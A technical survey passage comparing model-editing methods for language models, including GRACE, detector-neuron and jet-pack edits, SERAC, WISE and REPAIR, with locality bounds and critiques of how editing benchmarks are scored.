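Hartvigsen and colleagues edited three models, correcting a long sequence of errors in each. T5, with 60 million parameters, answered short factual questions. BERT, with 110 million, sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. GPT-2 XL wrote biographies, and each edit replaced an invented sentence with the matching one from Wikipedia. The table gives F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for T5, accuracy for BERT and perplexity (lower is better) for GPT-2 XL.

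| Model and task | Edits | Keys | Original task, before and after | Editing data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, question answering | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0.96 |
| BERT, court documents | 381 | 252 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL, text generation | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 → 15.84 | 132.7 → 7.14 |

Other editors did worse on the same sequences. Fine-tuning lowered T5's score on its original task to 0.56, and ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text to 30.28.

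Since deferral is exact, the losses on the original tasks must come from inputs that landed inside a ball. BERT's accuracy fell by 18 points on 914 older documents, so at least about 165 of them triggered an edit meant for another document. The design of the test may explain some of this loss. Hartvigsen and colleagues had relabelled the training documents to imitate changing categories, for example by filing First Amendment cases under civil rights. The edits then taught BERT the separate categories. If an older First Amendment case landed near an edited one, it would get the newer label, and the test would probably count that as an error.

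T5's 1,000 edits consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each, and GRACE needed only 137 keys to cover them all, which shows how far the edits generalised. In another test on T5, Hartvigsen and colleagues set ε_init to 0.1 and tracked rewordings not used as edits. About 60% of these eventually fell inside a key's ball. Larger radii captured more of them but harmed performance on the original task more.

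GRACE needed a new key for almost every edit to GPT-2 XL, because each correct sentence was unique. GPT-2 XL was the only one of the three models with the decoder-only design that most current language models use, and its test data contained no paraphrases. The original experiments therefore couldn't show how well GRACE generalises on decoder-only models.

### Paraphrases on decoder-only models

Later tests found that GRACE hardly generalises there at all. *WISE* (2024) reports results for Llama-2 7B, and *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) cover newer models. Each paper introduces a rival editor, but their results agree closely on this weakness. The table gives GRACE's scores.

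| Source | Model | Edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WISE* | Llama-2 7B | 1 | 99% | 36% | 100% |
| *WISE* | Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| *REPAIR* | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 97% | 41% | 98% |
| *REPAIR* | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| *REPAIR* | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 1,000 | 63% | 7% | 81% |
| *HoReN* | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 99% | 5% | 100% |
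| *HoReN* | SEA-LION 32B | 10,000 | 43% | 2% | 100% |

The tables in *HoReN* show GRACE succeeding on 41–46% of edited prompts for SEA-LION 32B and about 60% for GPT-OSS 20B, although the paper's text says the rate is at least 99% in every case. On those two models, gradient descent apparently often failed to find a value that worked.

*WISE* traces the weak generalisation to the radii. It followed 15 edits to Llama-2 7B and found that the radii shrank exponentially as edits with different answers collided, until the paraphrases lay outside them. Initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all gave the same poor result, because a split sets the radius to half the distance between two keys, whatever it was before. Even an initial radius of 500 therefore lasts only until the first collision. If the next conflicting edit lands inside the smaller ball, the radius shrinks by more than half.

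After a split, a paraphrase falls inside the ball only if it is less than half as far from the key as the conflicting edit. Hidden states in decoder-only models often don't meet this condition. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) measured distances between last-token vectors in CodeLlama, a code-generation model. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings overlapped heavily with the distances to unrelated requests, so no fixed radius could separate the two groups.

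Besides missing every ball, some paraphrases may land in the wrong one. A paraphrase that misses every ball gets the original model's answer, and Llama-2 7B scored 36% on this dataset before any editing. GRACE's paraphrase score after one edit was also 36%, as expected if the edit had no effect on paraphrases. But after 1,000 edits it was 8%. Unless the scoring differed, many paraphrases must have landed in another edit's ball and received the wrong correction. Wang and colleagues give an example of such an error, but don't say which of two earlier editors, WISE or GRACE, produced it. Asked when the fifth season of a series would come out, the edited model answered "2006", the answer from an earlier edit about athletics.

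Fang, Xie and Ran attribute part of the problem to comparing vectors by distance. They argue that a vector's direction identifies the fact, while its length mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. Their editor, HoReN, keeps GRACE's codebook but compares only directions. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 edits, this change alone raised the paraphrase score from 7% to 33%. HoReN also moves the input's vector a tenth of the way towards a weighted average of the stored keys before looking for a match, with the closest keys weighted most. Adding this step raised the score to 93%.

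These gains make the region harder to state. The weighted average involves every key in the codebook, so a new edit can shift the boundaries of all the earlier ones, if only slightly. The paper's claim that adding entries does not move existing boundaries therefore can't be exactly true of its own formula. Deferral is still exact when no entry matches. However, HoReN's locality was only 63–68% on WikiBigEdit, whose test questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. The scores near 100% in the table therefore depend partly on how different the unrelated prompts were from the edited facts.

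### A test on medical images

GRACE's locality fell much further in Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*. They edited four models that answer questions about medical scans and had them write their answers freely. After a sequence of GRACE edits, the models answered correctly on 33–54% of the edited cases and on 15–39% of rewordings of the edited question that the model had previously got wrong.

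They also asked other questions about the same scan, all of which the models had answered correctly before. Only 33–67% of those answers were still correct. When a scan showed several findings, at most 15% of the correct answers about the other findings stayed correct.

These results do not contradict the guarantee, because an answer can change only if the gate opens. Two questions about one scan share most of their input, and Zhu and colleagues found that the models' hidden states are similar even for random pairs, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. A ball wide enough to include a rewording can therefore easily include a different question too.

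The low success rate on the edited cases is weaker evidence against the original design. Zhu and colleagues say their version of GRACE stores modified layer weights instead of a single vector and trains colliding edits one after another on the same weights. A later edit can therefore overwrite an earlier one, even at the earlier edit's own key.

They also tested BalancEdit, which sets each radius individually as a weighted average of the distances from the edited input to a rewording and to a blank image. BalancEdit corrected 48–59% of rewordings, more than GRACE on all four models, and 55–77% of the answers to other questions about the same scan stayed correct. But the best weighting differed widely between the two models on which Zhu and colleagues compared settings, so an engineer would have to retune it for each new model.

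## How likely a stored edit is to fire on an unrelated prompt

We can put an upper bound on the share of prompts whose hidden states fall inside a GRACE ball, even though nobody can list them all. Sutton and colleagues proved such a bound for edits that a single neuron switches on. It depends on how often two random prompts produce nearly the same hidden state, and the same argument applies to GRACE.

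### The detector neuron

In these edits, one neuron recognises a chosen prompt, the trigger, and the neuron's outgoing weights supply the correction. The engineer runs the model on the trigger and takes the last token's hidden state at one layer, rescaled to length 1. Call this vector τ. For any other hidden state, rescaled in the same way to give x, the neuron computes

f(x) = α(x·τ − 1 + θ)

and passes the result on only if it is positive. For vectors of length 1, x·τ is the cosine of the angle between them, so the neuron fires when that cosine exceeds 1 − θ. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000. The neuron then gives 50 at the trigger itself, 0 at a cosine of 0.995 and −50 at 0.99, so it fires only within about 5.7° of τ.

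The correction is the neuron's output times a vector u, which is fitted by gradient descent so that the model gives the new answer at the trigger. The correction therefore fades to zero towards the edge of the region, whereas GRACE's correction changes abruptly there. A prompt just inside the edge receives only part of the correction and may keep its old answer.

The engineer can write the edit into an existing block by overwriting the neuron with the smallest incoming weights. This removes whatever that neuron did before, and the theorem doesn't cover that loss. The loss was small on one short benchmark, where GPT-J's accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44%. Accuracy fell by the same amount when Sutton and colleagues removed the neuron without adding an edit.

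Their other option, the jet-pack block, leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds a new block to the model:

J(h) = h + W₂ ReLU(W₁(h − μ)/‖h − μ‖ + b)

Each edit has one row of W₁, one entry of b and one column of W₂, and deleting them removes the edit. If no detector fires, ReLU returns exactly zero and the hidden state h passes through unchanged. The vector μ is the average hidden state over a sample of ordinary text. Subtracting it removes a component that the hidden states share, which spreads their directions out. (The paper also warns that someone with access to a model's weights could use such edits maliciously.)

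### Intrinsic dimension

The theorem measures how spread out the hidden states are with a quantity from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning*. For two independent random draws x and y, the separability-based intrinsic dimension is

n(δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

With δ = 0, the condition means that x's component in the direction of y is at least as long as y. This rarely happens when n is high, so a flat boundary through y separates y from almost any other point.

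The −1 and the base of 2 make n equal the ordinary dimension when the points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If x is at distance t from the centre, y must lie in a smaller ball of radius t/2, which fills a fraction (t/2)^d of the volume. The average of t^d is 1/2, so the probability is 1/2^(d+1) and n = d.

For vectors of length 1, (x − y)·y equals x·y − 1, so the condition depends only on the angle between x and y. The theorem uses δ = 2θ(θ − 2). With θ = 0.005, the cosine must be at least 0.980, which means an angle of at most about 11.5°. Two random prompts are this close with probability 2^−(1+n).

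At this setting, n no longer equals the ordinary dimension. A separate calculation gives an n of about 20 for points spread evenly over a sphere in nine-dimensional space.

### The bound

Suppose an edit fires on a share p of random prompts. Two independent prompts then both fire it with probability p². If both do, each is within 5.7° of τ, so they are within 11.5° of each other. It follows that p² is at most 2^−(1+n), and therefore

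p ≤ 2^−(1+n)/2

where the whole of (1+n)/2 is in the exponent. The table shows what this allows for different values of n.

| n | Share of random pairs within 11.5° | Limit for one edit | Limits added over 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | About 1 in a million | 0.098% | 98% |
| 29 | About 1 in a billion | 0.003% | 3% |
| 39 | About 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

At n = 19, a single edit looks safe, but the theorem doesn't rule out nearly every prompt triggering at least one of 1,000 edits. At n = 39, the chance that an unrelated prompt triggers a given edit is at most about one in a million, so at most one prompt in a thousand could trigger any of 1,000 edits.

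The sum is so pessimistic because the theorem holds for any trigger, including one in the most crowded part of the space. If the triggers were random draws from the same distribution as the prompts, the average edit would fire on at most 2^−(1+n) of prompts, rather than the square root of that. At n = 19, the total for 1,000 edits would be at most 0.1% instead of 98%. The paper doesn't include this calculation, and real edits may fire more often than random ones if engineers mostly correct answers to questions that many users ask in similar words.

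### GRACE and Transformer-Patcher

GRACE compares distances instead of angles, but the two tests are equivalent for vectors of length 1. The squared distance between x and τ is 2 − 2x·τ, so a neuron with threshold θ fires exactly when x is within √(2θ) of τ. A θ of 0.005 corresponds to a deferral radius of 0.1. GRACE also requires τ to be the nearest key, which can only shrink the region where the edit fires, so the bound still holds.

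The normalisation is convenient but not essential. Any two vectors inside a ball of radius ε are less than 2ε apart, so the share of prompts that fire a GRACE edit is at most the square root of the share of random pairs less than 2ε apart. This version of the limit isn't in the paper, and the engineer has to recompute it when GRACE expands a radius.

At layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues measured an n of 13.9 for the hidden states that GRACE uses and 16.7 for the centred ones that the jet-pack uses. The chance that one edit fires on an unrelated prompt is therefore at most about 0.57% with GRACE and 0.22% with the jet-pack. In their tests, though, the two fired about equally often.

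An earlier editor had already used added neurons. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, froze the original model and added one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake, or for each wrong token in generated text. If q is the vector entering that layer, the new output is

FFN(q) + Act(q·k + b)v

where Act is the activation function. This has the same form as a jet-pack edit, but Transformer-Patcher learns k and b by training instead of computing them from the trigger. One part of the training loss makes the neuron fire on the mistake, and another, the memory loss, discourages it from firing on up to 40,000 stored vectors from other inputs. Those vectors are its preservation set.

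Huang and colleagues corrected about 139 question-answering mistakes in a row in BART, a language model with 139 million parameters. The edited model kept 99.6% of its original test accuracy with the memory loss and only 15.4% without it. Adding a separate neuron therefore does not by itself make an edit local. On normalised vectors, the neuron fires inside a cap of the sphere, as Sutton and colleagues' detector does, but training does not guarantee that the cap is small. An engineer could measure the cap's angle after training and apply the same bound.

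In a longer run, Transformer-Patcher made 2,308 edits to BART. The model retained 97% of the corrections and 94.8% of its original test accuracy.

### Tests at different depths

Sutton and colleagues tested their edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. They inserted 1,000 corrections from each of two datasets, one at a time, at various depths. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same dataset fired a detector. In early layers, n was lower, so the theorem's limit was weaker, and it was harder to find an output vector that produced the new answer.

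The limit also depended on the threshold. At θ = 0.05, which widens the region to about 18° around the trigger, it was roughly 10% or more in most layers.

They then put 1,000 or 4,000 edits into a jet-pack. The detectors rarely fired on the wrong prompt, except in Mamba's early layers, where edits set off one another more often. In the largest test, each model received 10,000 CounterFact edits at a single layer. The firing rates below count a prompt if it set off any of the 10,000 edits, whereas the theorem's limits apply to a single edit.

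| Model and layer | Limit for one edit, Wikipedia | Prompts that fired any edit, Wikipedia | Limit for one edit, CounterFact | Prompts that fired any edit, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 0.07% | 0% | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 0.22% | 0% | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 0.05% | 0% | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The limits all exceed 100% when added over 10,000 edits, so they rule nothing out. The version for random triggers gives lower totals on CounterFact, about 3% for Llama, 7% for GPT-J and 23% for Mamba, but these are still well above the observed rates.

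At least 99.8% of the edits produced the new answer, but Sutton and colleagues had excluded any edit for which they couldn't find a working output vector. They didn't measure success on paraphrases because they meant each edit to change the answer to only one prompt.

Single edits also disturbed the model less than ROME edits did. An edit written into an existing block raised perplexity on the original model's completions of other CounterFact prompts by an average of 0.07% in Llama and 0.08% in GPT-J, compared with 3.6% and 6.8% for ROME.

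### What the theorem guarantees

Sutton and colleagues describe their limit as a worst-case guarantee. It holds for whichever prompt an engineer chooses as the trigger, but it is an average over the prompts that users send. A limit of 0.1% therefore allows an edit to fire every time on one particular unrelated question, provided that such questions make up no more than 0.1% of users' prompts.

REASSURE guarantees locality for every raw input beyond the patch's margin, however often that input occurs. A jet-pack has a comparable guarantee for hidden states, because it changes nothing outside the detectors' regions. The theorem adds an estimate of how many prompts fall inside those regions, which Fu and Li don't provide for patches on features.

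The average also depends on the choice of prompts. For Mamba, the limit in the table is nearly ten times as high on CounterFact as on Wikipedia. An engineer would need a sample that resembles the prompts the deployed model will receive.

Even with the right kind of prompts, n has to be estimated, and the 2023 paper left open how well a sample can do this. In one figure, Sutton and colleagues estimated n from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts. These form about 200 million pairs, so if n were above roughly 27, the expected number of close pairs would be less than one. Confirming an n of 39 directly would take at least about 1.5 million prompts, because a smaller sample would be expected to contain less than one close pair. The one-in-a-million limit is therefore mathematically correct but hard to establish for a real model.

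Testing the finished edits can give a tighter bound than the theorem. In the largest test, none of the roughly 19,500 Wikipedia prompts triggered any of the 10,000 edits. By a standard statistical rule, we can be 95% confident that the chance of such a prompt triggering any of these edits is below about 0.015%. The theorem's limit for Llama is 0.07% for each edit separately. However, the theorem also covers edits that nobody has written yet, using a single estimate of n.

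Both figures are for one hidden state per prompt, but the detector runs at every token, so an edit has many chances to fire in a long document. If the upper limit for a single edit is 0.07% per token, the limit on its chance of firing at least once in 1,000 tokens is 70%.

A stored edit is most likely to fire wrongly on prompts that share most of their words with the trigger. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The hidden state for that prompt is often closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". GRACE's radii have the same problem, although the example doesn't show that the Portsmouth prompt would fall within 5.7° of the trigger.

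The best layer for avoiding random prompts may be a poor one for avoiding prompts with similar wording but a different meaning. Sutton and colleagues found that n was highest about halfway through the model and recommend placing edits there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded sentence with another meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, word overlap caused the most errors at around 40–60% of the model's depth. The models separated the two kinds of sentence more reliably only in later layers when tested with last-token vectors, which these edits use.

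## How SERAC and other retrieval editors decide when an edit applies

GRACE and the jet-pack apply an edit when a new hidden state is close to a stored one, so whether an edit applies depends on how the edited model arranges its hidden states. SERAC's gate uses the text of the prompt instead.

### The routing rule

SERAC keeps each edit as text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For a new input x, the scope classifier g gives every stored edit a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x falls within that edit's scope. SERAC takes the edit with the highest score, z*, and returns

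h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

where f is the base model. The counterfactual model h, a second small network, receives the edit and the input joined together, and answers as if the edit were true.

Mitchell and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier for SERAC. One processes the edit and the input together, so that attention can compare their words. The other, which needs less compute, produces a vector for each text and uses the negative squared distance between the vectors as the log of the probability that the edit applies. Taken literally, this formula gives a probability of at least one half, so the edit applies, when the distance is at most √(ln 2), or about 0.83. This second classifier therefore works much like GRACE's distance test, but with one fixed radius for all edits and vectors trained to fit that radius.

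### The two training losses

Training requires a dataset of example edits. Each edit z comes with in-scope inputs x_in, their correct answers y_in, and out-of-scope inputs x_out. The classifier minimises the average of

−log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))

and the counterfactual model minimises the average of

−log p_h(y_in | z, x_in)

where p_h is the probability that h gives to the correct answer. The two networks train separately, and neither needs the base model's weights or gradients. Mitchell and colleagues could therefore attach the same editor to T5 models of several sizes, with nearly identical results. To make a new edit, an engineer only adds a line of text to the memory.

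### What follows from the rule

If every stored edit scores below 0.5, SERAC's output is exactly the base model's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that adding edits to SERAC one by one gives exactly the same model as adding them all at once. GRACE lacks this property because its splits depend on the order of the edits.

The rule also implies, though the paper doesn't say so, that the risk of a false match can only grow as the memory fills. Each edit's score is independent of the other edits, so a new edit can divert an input from the base model but can never send one back. If two edits score 0.7 and 0.6 for a question, a new edit that scores 0.8 would be used instead, but the question still wouldn't go to the base model. Mitchell and colleagues found almost no decline with up to 75 edits, which is few by current standards.

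There is no proof that SERAC's classifier picks the right prompts for an edit, or that its counterfactual model answers them correctly. The classifier might not even select the edited prompt itself, because the stored text also includes the answer, which makes its vector differ from the prompt's. In GRACE, by contrast, an edit's key is at distance zero from its own prompt.

### SERAC beside a patch network

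If f and h stand for vectors of output scores, SERAC's output can be written in the same form as REASSURE's:

f(x) + s(x)(h(z*, x) − f(x))

where s(x) is 1 if the gate is open and 0 otherwise. REASSURE looks for the smallest correction that meets the specification. SERAC's correction removes the base model's answer entirely, so a false match is costly. In one test, the counterfactual model answered only 12.3% of unrelated questions correctly, and only 4.2% of unrelated questions that resembled the edit.

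Because SERAC's region consists of texts instead of hidden states like GRACE's, an engineer can test whether a prompt falls inside it without running the base model. But the region contains whatever the classifier accepts, so it has no simple description like REASSURE's linear inequalities.

### SERAC's results and errors

Mitchell and colleagues applied ten edits at a time. In the basic question-answering test, the in-scope inputs were paraphrases. The harder version added consequences of the edit and out-of-scope questions with similar wording. In the fact-checking test, the edit was new evidence, and the model had to judge whether a claim was true.

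| Test | In-scope answers correct | Out-of-scope answers changed | Best rival on in-scope answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 98.6% | 0.9% | 94.4% |
| Harder question answering | 91.3% | 2.8% | 51.5% |
| Fact-checking | 87.7% | 5.1% | 62.7% |

SERAC's best rival in both question-answering tests was a simple forerunner of GRACE, which returned a stored answer whenever the new hidden state was close enough to a stored one. It handled paraphrases well, but a stored answer doesn't help when a question about a consequence of the edit needs a different answer.

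Mitchell and colleagues also measured how often each part of SERAC was right:

| Input | Gate, harder questions | Counterfactual model, harder questions | Gate, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% | |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% | 70.6% |

Most of SERAC's failures came from the classifier that decides whether an edit applies. In fact-checking, it wrongly applied edits to 29% of the claims that were related to the evidence but not settled by it. Numbers were particularly difficult, since a single vector may not preserve the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths. With a classifier that encodes the edit and the input separately, SERAC changed 24.7% of out-of-scope answers in this test. A classifier that reads them together reduced this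 to 7–10%, depending on the network.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested SERAC on GPT-2 XL with 1,200 edits to moral judgements, such as replacing "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam demonstrates. SERAC succeeded on nearly every edited prompt but on only about three-quarters of rewordings. On prompts about other actions, the measured change in probability was zero, as expected if the gate stayed closed. Ripa and Davies describe their locality test as limited.

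### Questions that combine facts

SERAC retrieves only one edit for each input. If one edit names a company's new chief executive and another changes that person's birthplace, answering a question about where the chief executive was born requires both. If only one of the facts is an edit, the counterfactual model has to supply the other from its own knowledge. In the question-answering tests, that model was T5-small, which is much smaller than the 770-million-parameter base model.

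Other retrieval editors also have trouble with such questions. *FAME* (2024) tested editors on questions that chain two to five facts. The best, SKEME, scored 0.96 on questions with two facts but 0.17 on those with five. The score of MeLLo, an earlier retrieval editor, fell from 0.27 to 0.07.

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that part of the problem was a gate that could not defer to the base model. Singh's program split each question into steps and looked for a stored edit at every step. It answered 5% of questions correctly, compared with 22.5% when the model answered directly. Most questions involved only one edited fact, and the program stopped without an answer when it reached a step with no stored edit. Letting the base model answer those steps raised accuracy to 47.5%.

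### The Defer baseline

Comparisons often use a substitute for SERAC called Defer. Hartvigsen and colleagues built it for the GRACE paper, where editors have no example edits to train on. Defer adds two single-layer networks at one layer of the model and has no edit memory. One network decides whether to keep the model's vector, and the other supplies the replacement. Both train on each error as it arrives.

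After 1,000 edits to T5, Defer scored 0.31 on the edited questions and 0.72 on the model's original task. Both scores are the same as before editing, as they would be if the gate had rarely opened. On GPT-2 XL, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 16 to 8,184, while the edited sentences remained as improbable as before.

These results provide little evidence about SERAC, whose classifier learns from labelled examples on both sides of the boundary. Yet *WISE* lists SERAC and Defer in the same row of its comparison of methods, and Wang and colleagues cite the SERAC paper as the source of Defer. The main results tables in both papers include Defer but not SERAC.

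### WISE and routed side memories

The WISE editor copies one MLP matrix W and trains only the copy, W′, which it calls a side memory. For each key k, it computes

‖(W′ − W)k‖

and uses the copy only if the result exceeds a threshold. This is the size of the shift that the edited matrix would cause, the same quantity that determines how far a ROME edit disturbs other keys. WISE therefore cancels the edit completely wherever the shift would be small.

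A margin loss trains the copy to produce small shifts for unrelated prompts and large ones for edited prompts. The threshold is the smallest shift recorded for any edit so far. The resulting region has the opposite shape to GRACE's. The editor defers for keys in a convex set around zero and applies the edit for all other keys, however far they are from the edited ones.

The table compares Defer, WISE and REPAIR, a successor to WISE. The Llama-2 rows come from *WISE* and the Qwen2.5 rows from Wang and colleagues.

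| Model | Editor | Edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Defer | 1 | 68% | 58% | 56% |
| Llama-2 7B | Defer | 1,000 | 3% | 3% | 74% |
| Llama-2 7B | WISE | 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | WISE | 1,000 | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Defer | 1,000 | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WISE | 1,000 | 44% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | REPAIR | 1,000 | 72% | 70% | 67% |

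WISE depends heavily on its margin loss to keep unrelated answers unchanged (locality). Without that loss, only 72% of them stayed the same after 1,000 edits to Llama-2, though success on the edited prompts rose from 77% to 84%.

*WISE* also tested a version with several side memories that the gate must choose between. After 3,000 edits, the average of the three scores was 0.73, compared with 0.82 when the right memory was always chosen. Locality was 100% in both cases, so wrong choices lowered the scores on edited prompts and paraphrases by about 13 points on average.

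Wang and colleagues found that, over long runs, the shifts for edited, reworded and unrelated prompts overlap, so no threshold can separate them. REPAIR groups similar edits during training, and it deletes and retrains the side memory with the most errors. On Qwen2.5, this greatly improved results on paraphrased prompts but not locality.

### Current retrieval editors

Mitchell and colleagues also tried putting the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt. T5 then answered only 48.7% of in-scope questions correctly, which is why SERAC needed a separate counterfactual model to answer them. Newer models use such prompts much better, and some recent editors have dropped the counterfactual model.

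Newer retrieval editors use more elaborate gates to decide whether an edit applies. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) argues that plain similarity search can return irrelevant facts and miss useful ones, so its editor adds a trained selector that judges each retrieved fact. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) presents VICE, an editor for questions about images, which also retrieves a candidate before checking its scope. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) compares several routers and chooses a trained network for CounterFact but a general text-embedding model for two other datasets.

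RILKE, from *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), trains a separate module for each fact and selects one by the similarity of hidden states. A stored training query always matches its own entry exactly, but a reworded query usually, though not always, retrieves the right module.

Singh's editor, INLAY, finds edits with a sentence encoder and raises the score of each token in the stored answer. A gate decides whether an edit applies, and when it is closed, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the base model's. One of the gate's tests requires the best match to beat the second-best by a margin, so adding a similar edit can close the gate and send a question back to the base model. This can't happen in SERAC, and it contradicts Singh's claim that INLAY's edits cannot interfere with one another.

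RippleEdits tests gates severely because it asks about other facts concerning the same subject. Singh used 100 edits and measured how often each model gave the right answer to consequences of the edit and to facts that should have stayed the same:

| Editor | GPT-J, consequences | GPT-J, unchanged facts | Qwen2.5 7B, consequences | Qwen2.5 7B, unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
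| New fact in the prompt | 45.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| WISE | 47.7% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 32.5% |
| INLAY | 31.3% | 5.1% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

WISE's scores suggest that its gate opened too readily on GPT-J and hardly at all on Qwen2.5, although WISE held all 100 edits at once while the other editors held only one. In a separate test, INLAY's gate opened for 97% of the questions it should have left alone. That fell to 67% after Singh added a check on which relation the question was about. In another experiment, raising a confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97.

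Singh also argues that current benchmarks cannot measure scope decisions. Across 1,689 benchmark questions, leaving the answer to the base model was never the only correct choice, because every question was about an edited fact. This conclusion is too broad, because CounterFact also has prompts about neighbouring subjects, and Singh reports that INLAY changes about 17% of GPT-J's answers to them.

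### What could be certified

A proof that SERAC's classifier sends every prompt in a set to the base model would also show that the edited system and the base model give the same outputs on those prompts. The proof would only require analysing the classifier, however large the base model was, and it would still hold if someone replaced the base model.

Running the classifier is enough to check a finite list of prompts. When a new edit arrives, the engineer only needs to score that edit against each prompt on the list, and can reject or reword it if any score reaches 0.5.

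Word substitutions are a natural next step. A ten-word question with four permitted substitutes for each word has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions, and an engineer could run a small classifier on each one. A twenty-word question has about 95 trillion, too many to check individually, so the engineer would need to bound the classifier's score over the whole set at once. Uddin and colleagues prove properties of small transformers over whole sets of token sequences, and their methods might extend to a small gate. The papers on SERAC, WISE, REPAIR and INLAY contain no certificate of this kind.

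The engineer would also have to choose the substitutes carefully. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, replacing the USS Lawrence with the USS Sumner puts a question outside the edit's scope, so the gate should block the edit.

Certifying the corrected answers would take more work, because the engineer would have to show that the gate opens for every version of the question, that SERAC selects the right edit, and that the counterfactual model then gives the right answer.

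## Why passing an editing benchmark is not a proof

The evidence for ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and SERAC is mainly benchmark scores, many of them from tests that are easier than ordinary use. More realistic tests show more accurately how well the editors work, but they still check only the prompts in the test set.

### What the standard tests ask

CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has 21,919 records. Each has a false statement to insert, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. One record changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, so its neighbouring subjects are other native speakers of French. The edit passes if the model gives "English" a higher probability than "French" for Darrieux and "French" a higher probability than "English" for the others. Because the tests compare only these two words, a model that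 would answer "Spanish" can pass both.

The other common benchmark is zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 zsRE records, each with a fact to edit, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The unrelated facts cover so many topics that an edit rarely affects them. Five editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on these facts, but between 30.9% and 75.4% on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the zsRE score on unrelated facts is not a sensitive measure of damage.

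Researchers often score zsRE answers with teacher forcing, where the test supplies the correct answer up to each token and the model has to predict only the next one. If the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that receives "Massachusetts" may complete the name whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and found that the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset's answer on only about 33% of them. With teacher forcing, the model got 40.6% of tokens right on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether it knew the fact.

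Teacher forcing also raises success rates for edits. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same AlphaEdit edits at 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. The unedited model scored 45.7% and 18.1%. They also found that an edited model could write the new answer but pick the old one when asked to choose between them, which they call surface compliance. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that reason about images, where an edit can count as successful under teacher forcing even though the model's own reasoning contradicts it.

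### How far success falls under realistic generation

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these scoring choices matter. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used editors to correct each model's wrong answers. The editors' average success rate was about 96% under the usual scoring, but 38.5% on Llama-2 7B under realistic conditions.

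The benchmark's difficulty explains little of this fall, because scores on zsRE and CounterFact also dropped when Yang and colleagues changed the scoring. To separate the causes, they tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. In the table of their results, each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with teacher forcing | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% |
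| With a short instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Model writes its own answer, cut to the correct length | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% |
| Model decides where to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% |

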